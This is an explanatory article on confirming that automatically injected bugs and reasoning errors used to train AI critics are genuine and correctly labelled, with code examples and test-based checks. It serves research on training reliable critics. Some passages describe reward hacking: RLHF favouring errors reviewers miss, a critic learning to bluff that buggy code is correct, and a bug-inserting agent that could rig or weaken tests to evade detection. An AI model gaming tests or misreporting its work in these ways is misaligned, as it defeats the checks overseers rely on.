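# Confirming that automatically injected errors are genuine and correctly labelled

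## Why inserted errors have to be checked

A critic is a model trained to point out flaws in work such as programs, mathematical solutions or written answers. Some critics explain their objections in words, some mark where the work goes wrong, and some give only a verdict, such as "buggy" or "correct". Developers use critics to help human reviewers, to filter a model's answers, and to supply rewards for training other models. Training a critic requires many examples of work with known flaws. An easy way to get them is to take correct work and deliberately add flaws, which are called injected errors.

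Programs and language models now insert many of these errors without human help. An edit can fail by leaving the work as sound as before, breaking more than intended, or entering the dataset with the wrong description. A critic trained on such examples may learn to object to sound work or to overlook real faults. An extra step before training therefore confirms that the error is real and its description is correct.

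### People miss flaws, and critics need known ones

The demand for critics grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. People compare several answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method therefore rewards answers whose errors people miss. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became subtler and harder for its trainers to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that training on human approval pushes a model toward work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive are likely to be ones that reviewers overlook.

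Planting flaws lets an experimenter measure how much people overlook. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, meaning code that passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Lack of effort explains little of this, since they did some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate reflects these particular defects more than reviewers in general.

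The researchers could count 71 defects only because they had inserted them. Nobody has such a count for ordinary model output, which makes it hard to reward a critic. Suppose a critic reports that a function mishandles empty lists. If somebody already knows about this defect, the reward is easy to set. Otherwise, a person has to investigate the claim and then search for any defects the critic missed.

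Experts can instead annotate the flaws in existing work, but few datasets of that kind exist, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five in *FindTheFlaws*, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Another option, which needs no known flaws, is to reward a critic whenever its advice leads to a better second attempt. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports trying several such indirect rewards on grade-school mathematics with a small model, and none produced a satisfactory critic. The advantage of injection is that whoever makes the flaw starts out knowing where it is.

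### CriticGPT: people insert the bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, learned mostly from bugs that people had inserted by hand. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) started from real requests to ChatGPT and the Python code it wrote in reply. They paid contractors to "tamper" with that code. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

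A contractor edited the answer to introduce a subtle bug, then wrote an explanation of it in the style of a code reviewer who had just found it. In one example, a function should return a list of n separate lists, and the original answer builds a new list each time. The contractor's version is `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but holds n references to a single list, so a change to one element appears in all of them. The explanation quotes the line and describes this effect. It serves as the error record, which is the dataset's information about an injected error, namely that it exists, where it is, what kind it is and why it is wrong.

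Next the contractor ran an existing critic on the tampered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. If the critic found the bug in all three, the contractor had to think of a trickier one. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it found that the bugs became noticeably subtler. The team replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the work. A filter of this sort also favours edits that contain no error, because failing to find a nonexistent bug counts as a miss too.

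The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one "gold critique" made from the contractor's own explanation. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the recorded bug, whether it left out other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained CriticGPT against it. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

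Recording each inserted error helped mainly by making the raters more consistent. Two people judging the same critique agreed much more often on whether it had caught the recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or nitpicking. When they had to choose the better of two critiques, they often disagreed on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code, but agreed much more often when the code contained an inserted bug with a description beside it. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code, and those critics did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The team suspected that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to isolate because GPT-4 stood in for the human raters in this comparison, and dropping the tampered code also left the critics with fewer examples that contained a serious bug.

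Tests of CriticGPT also gave a rough idea of how much ordinary review misses. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless, and asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators re-rated answers rated flawless, without a critique, they marked only 6% comparably low. Some of that gap is due to selection, since the 24% counts only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged.

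The bugs that contractors inserted were more severe than ChatGPT's own and harder for people to find, and the plain version of CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore proposed training models to insert bugs, which they expected to be closer to the mistakes an assistant makes in practice.

### What is lost when a model inserts the bugs

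*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learns to insert bugs by training on real bug fixes in reverse, turning the repaired code back into the faulty code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent is rewarded for inserting bugs that pass a set of consistency checks and that a second agent can fix, but only rarely.

With CriticGPT, the contractor who inserted each bug also vouched for it. That contractor understood the code, having read the request and chosen an edit that should break something, and could describe the fault and later recognise it in a critique. The tampering procedure included no separate test to prove that the new code failed, so it relied on the contractor's word. Contractors were not neutral, since they tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did.

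When no person inserts the error, the edit can differ from its recorded description. In one version of *SWE-at-Scale*, a first model writes down a bug pattern (where to edit, what to change, what effect to expect) and a second model carries it out. The second model receives the pattern as an ordinary code change request that doesn't mention a bug. This is meant to keep the model's own bug-writing habits out of the result. Because the description comes from the plan and the code from its execution, somebody has to check that the two match.

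A small edit can introduce a real error or leave the work correct. For example, a function in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) computes the nth term of an arithmetic progression as `a + (n - 1) * d`. Changing `n - 1` to `n - 2` creates a real bug. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n equal to 5, the original returns 9 and the altered version returns 7. Changing the expression to `a + d * (n - 1)` never affects the result, so this edit is an ineffective corruption, an intended error that leaves the work correct. If the dataset lists it as a bug, the function has a false error label, and a critic loses reward for correctly accepting the function and gains reward for inventing a defect. A dataset can also contain unrecorded errors, which are real flaws that were in the original or that the edit created by accident. A critic that correctly reports one can lose reward. Even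 when a recorded error is real, its location or type may be recorded incorrectly.

Training a code reviewer to raise false alarms makes it less useful. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT, which had shaped their methods but did not suit everyday use. In October 2025 the new reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company. Its developers accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer mistaken comments, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They consider a comment worth making only if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

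### The automated pipeline

An automated pipeline starts with a correct source, such as a reference program or a solved problem, and uses a rule or a model to insert an error. It records the error, then runs a check to decide whether to keep the example. The examples it keeps go into the critic's training data, usually alongside correct work so that the critic does not learn to flag everything as wrong.

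Bottman and Oblomkov's set-up, built to study when a model learns to bluff, is a small example with all of these stages. The sources are reference solutions from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The corruption changes one place in the program, the record is only that the program is buggy, and the check requires the altered program to fail a hidden test. Half of the programs in the training set are correct and half are buggy.

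The hidden test here is an oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Pipelines differ mostly in what they use for one:

- Tests run the original and the corrupted program on the same inputs and confirm the bug if the original passes where the corrupted version fails.
- Answer checks have a model carry on from a corrupted step of reasoning and see whether it still arrives at the known final answer.
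- Symbolic solvers and proof assistants apply formal rules to decide whether a step really follows from what precedes it.
- Model judges are language models that read the work together with its error record and decide whether the error is real and fits the description.
- Human samples are random portions of the data that people inspect to estimate how many wrong records remain.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict answer check, accepting a corrupted step only if a model succeeds at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the corrupted one. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a symbolic method. It builds corrupted steps from templates of logical rules and sorts them by whether they assert something false or reach a possibly true conclusion through invalid reasoning.

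### Two ways of training a critic

In supervised training, developers show the critic a piece of work with a finished critique or verdict and adjust the model until it reproduces such texts. A wrong record therefore becomes part of what the critic learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critique, a scoring procedure compares the outcome with the record or an oracle, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. A wrong record harms this kind of training by distorting the reward.

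Many critics are trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first fine-tune theirs on about 21,800 written critiques, keeping only those whose conclusion matches a human label for the step. They then train it on a mixture of correct steps and steps that a second model has corrupted, rewarding it with +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a critic to locate the decisive mistake in a long run by AI agents, where some of the mistakes are injected by a program. For this task, a training record that gives the wrong location is as bad as one that contains no error.

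Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the oracle can confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov's model can answer that a program is buggy and supply an input that exposes the fault, which the oracle confirms by running both the suspect program and a reference program. Or it can answer that the program is correct, which no finite set of tests can prove. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded the second answer without checking it. Even with bugs that a test had confirmed, the results depended on the size of this guaranteed reward. When it exceeded the expected reward for looking for a bug, training tended to produce a model that called buggy programs correct. When the expected reward for a bug report was three times the guaranteed one, both of the code models they tested called about half of the correct programs buggy.

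*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between injected and natural errors. It describes a critic trained to find places where a model has misquoted or left out data from a table. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, supplied the labels, and manual inspection found that a version of it that also saw the correct answers was 92.67% accurate. The critic needed supervised training before reinforcement learning, because it produced malformed output without it, but yes-or-no labels were enough after that. The trained critic had an F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, of 78.2%, against 69.5% for the same model without the training. Yang and colleagues then trained another critic on errors inserted by simple rules, which is faster and cheaper. This critic improved on material close to its training data but got worse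 on financial tables and on answers from an unfamiliar model. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the artificial errors. Wrongly labelled insertions could produce the same pattern, and F1 scores don't show which cause is responsible.

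## What makes an inserted error genuine and its label correct

Distinguishing a wrongly labelled insertion from one that is real but artificial requires a definition of a real error. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) points out that the software testing literature constantly uses the word "fault" but almost never defines it. The paper also objects to calling a program correct or faulty without mentioning requirements. For example, a function that adds up a list of numbers is faulty only if it was supposed to do something else, such as compute the average.

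### Errors are relative to a specification

An injected error is genuine if the original work meets its specification and the corrupted version does not. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing methods that tolerate some errors, treats a specification as a set of acceptable input-output pairs. A program is correct if every pair it produces is in that set.

Take a function that should return the largest element of a non-empty list of integers:

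```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function starts with the first element, goes through the rest, and keeps the larger value at each step. In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016) use the term "competence domain" for the inputs on which a program does what its specification requires. This function's competence domain is every non-empty list of integers, so the function is correct.

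Suppose a function returns the largest number in a list, and an edit shortens its loop to `xs[1:-1]`, which leaves out the last element. The function now returns 5 for [3, 5, 9]. It still returns 9 for [3, 9, 5], because the edit changes the output only when the last element is larger than all the others. If the numbers are all different and in random order, the probability of this is 1/n for a list of length n. The error is still genuine, because one acceptable input with a wrong output is enough.

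Changing `>` to `>=` has no such effect. The function now also replaces `best` when it meets an equal number, but for integers the returned value is always the same. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant, an edited program that behaves exactly like the original on every input. The edit would matter for elements that are equal but distinguishable. Python treats the integer 1 and the decimal number 1.0 as equal, so for the list [1, 1.0] the original returns 1 and the edited version returns 1.0. Whether this is an error depends on whether the specification says which of two tied elements to return. The documentation for Python's own `max` function once didn't say. In 2010 a contributor proposed, in Python's *Document 'stability' of builtin min() and max()*, documenting its existing behaviour on ties as a guarantee. Other programs could then rely on that behaviour, so the same edit to `max`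 would be a bug.

A third edit starts from `best = 0` instead of `best = xs[0]`. The function then returns 0 for [-5, -2], where it should return -2. It also returns 5 for [9, 3, 5], because the loop still begins at the second element and so never checks the first. On an empty list, the original raises an `IndexError` because there is no first element, whereas the edited version returns 0.

This may or may not be a second error. The documentation in Python's *Built-in Functions* describes `max` as returning the largest item of a "non-empty iterable", which leaves empty lists outside the specification. Diallo and colleagues hold a program responsible only for inputs that its specification covers, and count a test on any other input as passed. According to Real Python's *max()*, however, the current `max` raises a `ValueError` when it receives an empty list and no default value. The verdict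 on both versions of the example function changes with the requirement:

| Requirement for an empty list | Original (raises `IndexError`) | Edited version (returns 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Raise any exception | Acceptable | Error |
| Raise a `ValueError` | Error | Error |
| Return 0 | Error | Acceptable |

Under the last requirement, the edit fixes the program on one input but breaks it on many others. Diallo and colleagues call one program more correct than another only if it handles every input that the other handles, so neither version is more correct here. Their definition is useful when the source work is already imperfect, as much real code is. An edit clearly makes such code worse if the original handles every input that the edited version handles, plus at least one more.

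### The separate claims in an error record

An error record looks like a single label but contains several claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true. For the example function, they could fail as follows:

| Claim in the record | A way for it to be false |
|---|---|
| An error exists | The record lists the change to `>=` as a bug |
| It is here | The record for `xs[1:-1]` points to the comparison `x > best` |
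| It is of this kind | The record for `xs[1:-1]` calls it a wrong starting value |
| The explanation is right | The record says that `best = 0` fails only when every number is negative |
| There are no others | The record for `best = 0` omits the empty list, although the specification requires an exception |
| The paired clean example is clean | The specification requires a `ValueError`, which the original does not raise |

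How much each claim matters depends on what the critic produces. If it only gives verdicts, the claims that matter are that an error exists and that the clean version has none. A critic that also writes explanations can learn something wrong from any claim that is false.

Showing that an error exists takes more than showing that the work was changed. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct mathematical solutions, then asked volunteers to review about a tenth of the items. The volunteers judged that over 98% of the modifications differed from the original, but that over 92% were correct and reasonable.

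An error may not have a single correct location, because the same wrong program can have more than one repair. Diallo and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up elements 0 to N − 1 of an array when it should add up elements 1 to N. A programmer can either shift the loop's range by one or keep the range and read the next element each time. Either change makes the program correct, but making both breaks it again. Similarly, the `xs[1:-1]` error can be repaired either by restoring the loop or by starting from the larger of the first and last elements. A critic that suggests changing the first line has therefore found the bug, even though the inserted error was in the loop.

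In long texts, an error can also make passages wrong beyond the words that introduced it. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert errors that undermine key claims in machine learning papers, and recorded the original text, the modified text and an explanation. Changing the description of an algorithm's aim, for example, can make a statement about its running time wrong elsewhere in the paper. *FLAWS* therefore asked a model to list every passage the error affects, and accepted any of them as a correct location.

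An error's type is often a matter of choice. Song and colleagues sort their items into nine categories, but two of these, overconfident errors and rules borrowed from the wrong domain, are by definition special cases of a third, statements that contradict established facts. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered error categories unworkable, so they did not ask their experts to record types for *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find mistakes in mathematical solutions.

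A wrong explanation can be hard to notice when it is nearly right. "Fails only when every number is negative" would be a correct explanation of `best = 0` if the loop went through the whole list. But the loop skips the first number, so the bug also affects any list whose largest number is positive and appears only in first place. A critic trained on this record learns to give the familiar explanation without looking further.

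The claims that the corrupted version has no other errors and that the clean version has none both depend on the source being free of errors. Xi and colleagues used only papers that a major conference had accepted, which lowers but does not remove the risk of unrecorded errors. In mathematics, a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a faulty step. Experts working with Zheng and colleagues inspected correctly answered solutions by open models and found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems from GSM8K and 18.8% of those for competition problems from MATH. The rates were 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which both contain olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current ones may be lower. But if a developer treats such solutions as clean and injects one error into each, a single flawed solution can produce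 two wrong records, one for the supposedly clean version and one for the corrupted version.

### Hard cases in reasoning

For a chain of reasoning, the specification must define what each step has to achieve. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. This definition covers most cases, but datasets differ on several others.

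Redundant steps are true and follow from what came before, so they pass that definition. Song and colleagues still count them as errors, though they acknowledge that these steps don't affect correctness. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* also counts them as errors, and 1,185 of its 20,000 corrupted chains have a needlessly repeated step as their error. The guidelines for ProcessBench list faulty calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications, but not redundancy. In the example function, looping over all of `xs` would be redundant, since it compares the first element with itself and changes no result. Developers can reasonably want a critic that flags wasted steps. But if they mix these datasets without relabelling them, the critic may receive opposite labels for the same sort of step.

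A step can also be true without being justified. One of the chains in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* concerns a baker called Monkey Buns. According to one rule, he is in good spirits if either baking brings him joy or he makes animal-shaped pastries, but not both. He is gloomy, so either both are true or neither is. The correct chain first establishes that he makes the pastries and then concludes that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain draws the same conclusion without first establishing that he makes the pastries. Its remaining steps and final answer match those of the correct chain, so checking whether its statements and answer are true would not reveal the omission.

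The dataset records this as a missing prerequisite. The label is defensible but not clear-cut, because the missing fact follows from another rule and facts already available at that point, so an attentive reader could fill the gap. Mathematicians often omit such steps. Whether an omission is an error depends on how much the specification requires a solution to spell out, and Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

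In prose, an insertion meant as an error may only restate a limitation that the paper already had. Xi and colleagues used two models to insert errors, and people who checked 59 insertions from each rejected six by Gemini 2.5 Pro and two by GPT-5. The rejected insertions repeated an assumption, presented a simplification differently or drew attention to an existing limitation. Comparison with the original paper shows that such an insertion adds no error. If the limitation is an error, the original contained it too, and if it isn't, the edited paper is still sound.

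Propagated errors, meaning steps that reason validly from an earlier wrong result, are the most common source of disagreement about labels. Suppose a solution wrongly finds that x is 2 instead of 3, then calculates that x + 4 is 6. The addition is right, but the result is wrong for the original problem. Datasets handle the second step in different ways:

- ProcessBench leaves it unlabelled. Its annotators mark only the position of the earliest error, known as the first-error label.
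- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the solution up to each point instead of the individual step. Once the solution contains an error, every longer version of it does too.
- *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* marks the first wrong step and everything after it as negative, although it recalculates the later steps so that they follow from the wrong one.
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as correct if it merely restates the situation, and as incorrect if it uses the error to get further. If a model imagines a dog's bark and later chooses an answer because of it, the choice counts as an error about what is in the recording, like the original mistake.

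The choice affects the training of process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. A model trained to mark everything after an error as bad may also mark valid arithmetic as wrong. A model trained to judge each step only by the one before may mark a whole argument as correct even though it rests on a false premise. Labelling only the first error avoids most of this, but annotators must still agree on where that error is. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts the reference solutions and consulted up to five experts on each item, but still discarded about 30% of the items, mostly because no three experts agreed.

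### Genuine, difficult and realistic errors

A genuine error can be easy to find and may look nothing like the mistakes that models make. A version of `largest` that returns 0 for every list is obviously wrong, and few programmers or models would write it. Starting from `best = 0` is a more believable mistake.

Xi and colleagues filtered for genuineness and difficulty separately. They first asked the model that had inserted each error whether the error was valid, and about 99% passed. They then removed errors that the model considered too easy or could find by itself. After these filters and a check that the edited passage matched the text of the paper, 39% of Gemini's insertions and 7% of GPT-5's remained. If the first filter was roughly right, most of the discarded insertions were real errors but too easy.

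Realism can matter even when an error is genuine and correctly labelled. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to notice and repair mistakes in their own reasoning through supervised training alone. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In 80% of the training solutions, every step was correct. The others contained one to four injected errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the training signal so that the models would learn to react to errors without learning to produce them.

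The labels were about as reliable as labels can be, because a program made each error from a known correct step. But the correct solutions filled a cell only once its digit was forced, and half of the Sudoku errors filled one earlier. These errors broke a rule of the exercise more than a rule of Sudoku, and the digit could have been right by luck.

For multiplication, the injected errors also resembled natural ones. Wu and colleagues had studied the errors that models make after training only on correct solutions, such as failing to carry a digit. They then took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors for the first wrong step in each solution. The exact natural error was among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

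To test the trained models, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and let the model continue. The errors were either injected by the program or natural, meaning they came from a sister model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen detected 94% of the injected errors but 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma detected 83% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen detected 78% of natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the injected ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong step. Training on injected errors improved final accuracy by less than 5% on multiplication. On Sudoku, it improved accuracy by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

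Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. Their program could produce the right kinds of mistakes but put them in random places, whereas a model goes wrong in particular places. This makes sense for arithmetic, because the model can usually work out the correct result at a random step and see that the written one differs, but it is likely to go wrong again at a step where it tends to make mistakes. Context can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's largest reported drop was on Sudoku, where checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one.

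Yang and colleagues' table-reading critic got worse on unfamiliar material after training on rule-made errors. Wrong labels are not needed to explain this, because Wu and colleagues saw the same failure to transfer with almost perfect labels.

Critics usually review somebody else's work, which gives them an advantage these models lacked. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models correct a mistake more readily when it seems to come from outside than when the same mistake is in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average shortfall across fourteen open models at 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduces it by 89.3%. This suggests that a critic trained on injected errors could do better than Wu and colleagues' figures imply. It does not explain the gap they found, because they placed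 both injected and natural errors in the model's own unfinished solution.

The training method may also matter. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models practised solving problems with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the wrong answers appeared to be the model's own, reinforcement learning with these synthetic errors gave 43% higher accuracy than reinforcement learning without them. The gain was 60% when the wrong answers came from the user, and some of it carried over to subjects outside the training data. These models only had to solve the problem despite the wrong answers, which is easier than finding an error and saying what is wrong with it.

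## Confirming code bugs by running tests

Injected errors are easiest to confirm in code, because a computer can run it. Developers usually look for an exposing test, which the original program passes and the corrupted one fails.

### The exposing-test rule

Done thoroughly, the check has five steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program and keep those that pass. A test that already fails can't show that the edit did any damage.
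2. Apply the edit. Models often supply it as a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, which doesn't apply if those lines don't match the file.
3. Check that the corrupted program runs. A missing bracket can make every test fail, whatever the error record says is wrong.
4. Run the same tests on the corrupted program and look for at least one that now fails.
5. Repeat both runs and check that the same test passes and fails as before.

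The last step guards against flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the edit, such as a slow network. Suppose an edit is harmless and a test fails at random in 5% of runs. The probability that the test passes on the original program and fails on the edited one is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.8%. With ten such independent tests, the chance that at least one seems to expose a bug is about 39%. If the same test must show this pattern again on a second pair of runs, the chance falls to about 2%.

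The result also depends on which tests there are. The table shows what the versions of `largest` from the previous section return for two lists:

| Version | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 |
| Loop shortened to `xs[1:-1]` | 3 | 1 (wrong) |
| Starts from `best = 0` | 2 (wrong) | 2 |
| `>` changed to `>=` | 3 | 2 |

The list [1, 2] exposes the shortened loop, because its largest number is last, but not the wrong starting value. The list [3, 1, 2] exposes only the wrong starting value. A developer with only one of these tests would confirm one bug and discard the other. Neither list exposes the change to `>=`, which is an equivalent mutant for integers.

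### How many edits pass

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used the rule to collect 50,137 bugs from 128 Python projects, as exercises for agents that repair code. They accepted a project only if more than 80% of its existing tests passed. Then they generated candidate bugs in five ways, ran the project's tests on each one, and kept those that made at least one passing test fail. Overall, 50.1% of the candidates survived:

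| How the bug was made | Share that broke a test | Median number of tests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several candidate bugs | 96.9% | 15 |
| A model adds a bug to a function | 56.0% | 4 |
| A program makes random changes, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | 7 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4 |
| A model undoes an earlier code change | 33.8% | 3 |

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for a low yield: the tests didn't cover the changed code, or the edit caused no relevant problem. The yield alone doesn't separate the two, so these figures are not rates of genuine errors. The model that rewrites functions is given the function's name, parameters and description and isn't asked for a bug, so the new body it writes may well be correct.

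The 96.9% for combined bugs may include combinations of two edits where one is harmless, because the rule requires only that some test fails. An error record that lists both edits as bugs would be wrong about the harmless one.

Practical limits also exclude some genuine bugs. Yang and colleagues discarded every candidate that made the tests run for more than two minutes, which would include an edit that causes an endless loop.

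A high yield doesn't make the bugs useful for training either. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on repairs of four kinds of single bug, one kind at a time and with the same number of repairs for each. After training on bugs that a model had deliberately added, it solved 5.7% of the 500 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.6% to 9.2% for the other kinds. Criticising code is a different task from repairing it, but yield is no better a reason to choose a method for training critics.

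*SWE-at-Scale* applies the same test rule but allows up to five attempts per file. It obtained a usable bug for 94.0% of its targets when a model first described the bug in words, and for 72.6% when the model wrote the edit directly. These rates count targets with at least one success, so they aren't comparable with SWE-smith's per-edit rates. They also reflect a manual check, in which people rejected edits that only replaced code with something like `pass` or `return None`, because little can be learned from such edits even when they break many tests.

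### Stricter versions of the rule

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, write their version as a product, Q = E × V × T. Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so one failure is enough to reject the bug:

- E, executability, requires the original project and its tests to run, with a chosen set of target tests passing.
- V, validity, requires the patch to apply and to stay within limits on what it may edit.
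- T, target failure, requires the target tests to fail once the patch is in place.

Liang and colleagues also require a set of non-target tests to keep passing, and they reject catastrophic edits. These checks make it more likely that an edit broke one particular function of the program and left the rest intact. They can't rule out unrecorded errors in code that no test covers, and they exclude genuine bugs whose effects spread to other parts of the program.

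The model that inserts the bugs receives a penalty of 1.0 if the project no longer runs or the damage is catastrophic, and 0.4 if the patch is invalid in some other way. It receives no penalty for a valid edit that leaves the target tests passing. That seems right, because the edit may be a real bug that the tests do not detect.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* needs more checks, because its bug-inserting agent also does the measuring. The agent selects the tests, writes the script that runs them and writes a parser, a small program that reads the results. It also submits a second patch that deletes or weakens some tests, to hide the bug from the agent that must repair it. The full list of checks is:

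- **Test files:** They must all exist in the original project and include every file that the second patch changes.
- **Parser:** It must reliably turn the raw output into a list of tests that passed or failed.
- **Test script:** On the original code, it must produce more than a minimum number of passing tests.
- **Scope:** The bug must change at least a minimum number of files.
- **Bug validity:** At least a minimum number of the passing tests must fail once the bug is in place.
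- **Weakened tests:** Some of the failing tests must pass again after the second patch.
- **Inverse mutation testing:** For each changed file, the system restores only that file and leaves the rest of the bug in place. At least one failing test must then pass.

An agent whose submission fails any of these checks receives −1, the lowest reward. The reward for a bug that passes depends on how hard the bug is to solve, which can favour false labels.

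Inverse mutation testing partly solves the problem of combined bugs, since restoring a file with only harmless changes can't make a failing test pass. But it works on whole files, so it can't separate a harmless edit from a harmful one in the same file. It can also reject a real bug. If changes in two files each break the same test and no others, restoring either file alone leaves the test failing, so neither change seems to matter.

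The agent is told to leave out tests that fail on the original, possibly because they are flaky. A flaky test that happens to pass at that moment stays in. The paper's appendix also describes an agent that deliberately exploits randomness by writing a test that fails with a chosen probability. A second run could reveal such a test. The agent could avoid detection by making the result depend on the exact text of the program, with an exception that lets the original pass. The result would then be the same every time but show nothing about what the program does. Using only the project's own test files prevents this, but the agent could still put the random failure in the code and make the code too obscure to repair. The paper presents these strategies as theoretical.

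### Rewarding a counterexample

These pipelines run tests to confirm a label. In November 2026, Bottman and Oblomkov also ran code to check the critic's own claim. They altered the MBPP reference solutions by, for example, swapping an operator, shifting a constant by one or dropping a condition. They kept a bug only if the altered program failed at least one hidden test and the reference solution passed them all, which left 7,358 bugs across 726 of the 974 problems.

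The critic must supply a counterexample to earn the reward for calling a program buggy. The counterexample here is a single function call, and the oracle accepts it if the reference runs without error and the program under test returns something different, crashes or times out.

This confirms the claim without relying on the label. If an equivalent mutant were mislabelled as a bug, no call could distinguish it from the reference, so the critic would get no reward for flagging it.

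Requiring a valid counterexample also matters when the label is right. Before reinforcement learning, 73.5% of one code model's counterexamples for real bugs were valid. In the other cases, the model reached the right verdict but gave an input that didn't demonstrate the bug. If the reward had depended only on the verdict, the model would have been rewarded for those answers too.

The method still depends on the reference solution being correct. In this dataset the correct programs are copies of the reference, so the oracle compares each one with an identical program and can never accept a counterexample. If a reference contains an unrecorded error, a critic that finds it gets no reward.

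### What passing tests leave open

A failing test shows that a program does not behave as the test specifies. Passing tests are only weak evidence that a program is correct, because they cover only the inputs someone chose. For example, the shortened loop in `largest` gives a wrong answer for one in ten lists of ten different numbers in random order, so five such lists have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of all missing the bug. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 lists of ten numbers, but five lists are enough if each has only two numbers.

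Professional test suites have the same weakness. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined repairs that were written by three AI tools and had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted repairs failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each repair from the developers' own, and found that 29.6% of the repairs behaved differently.

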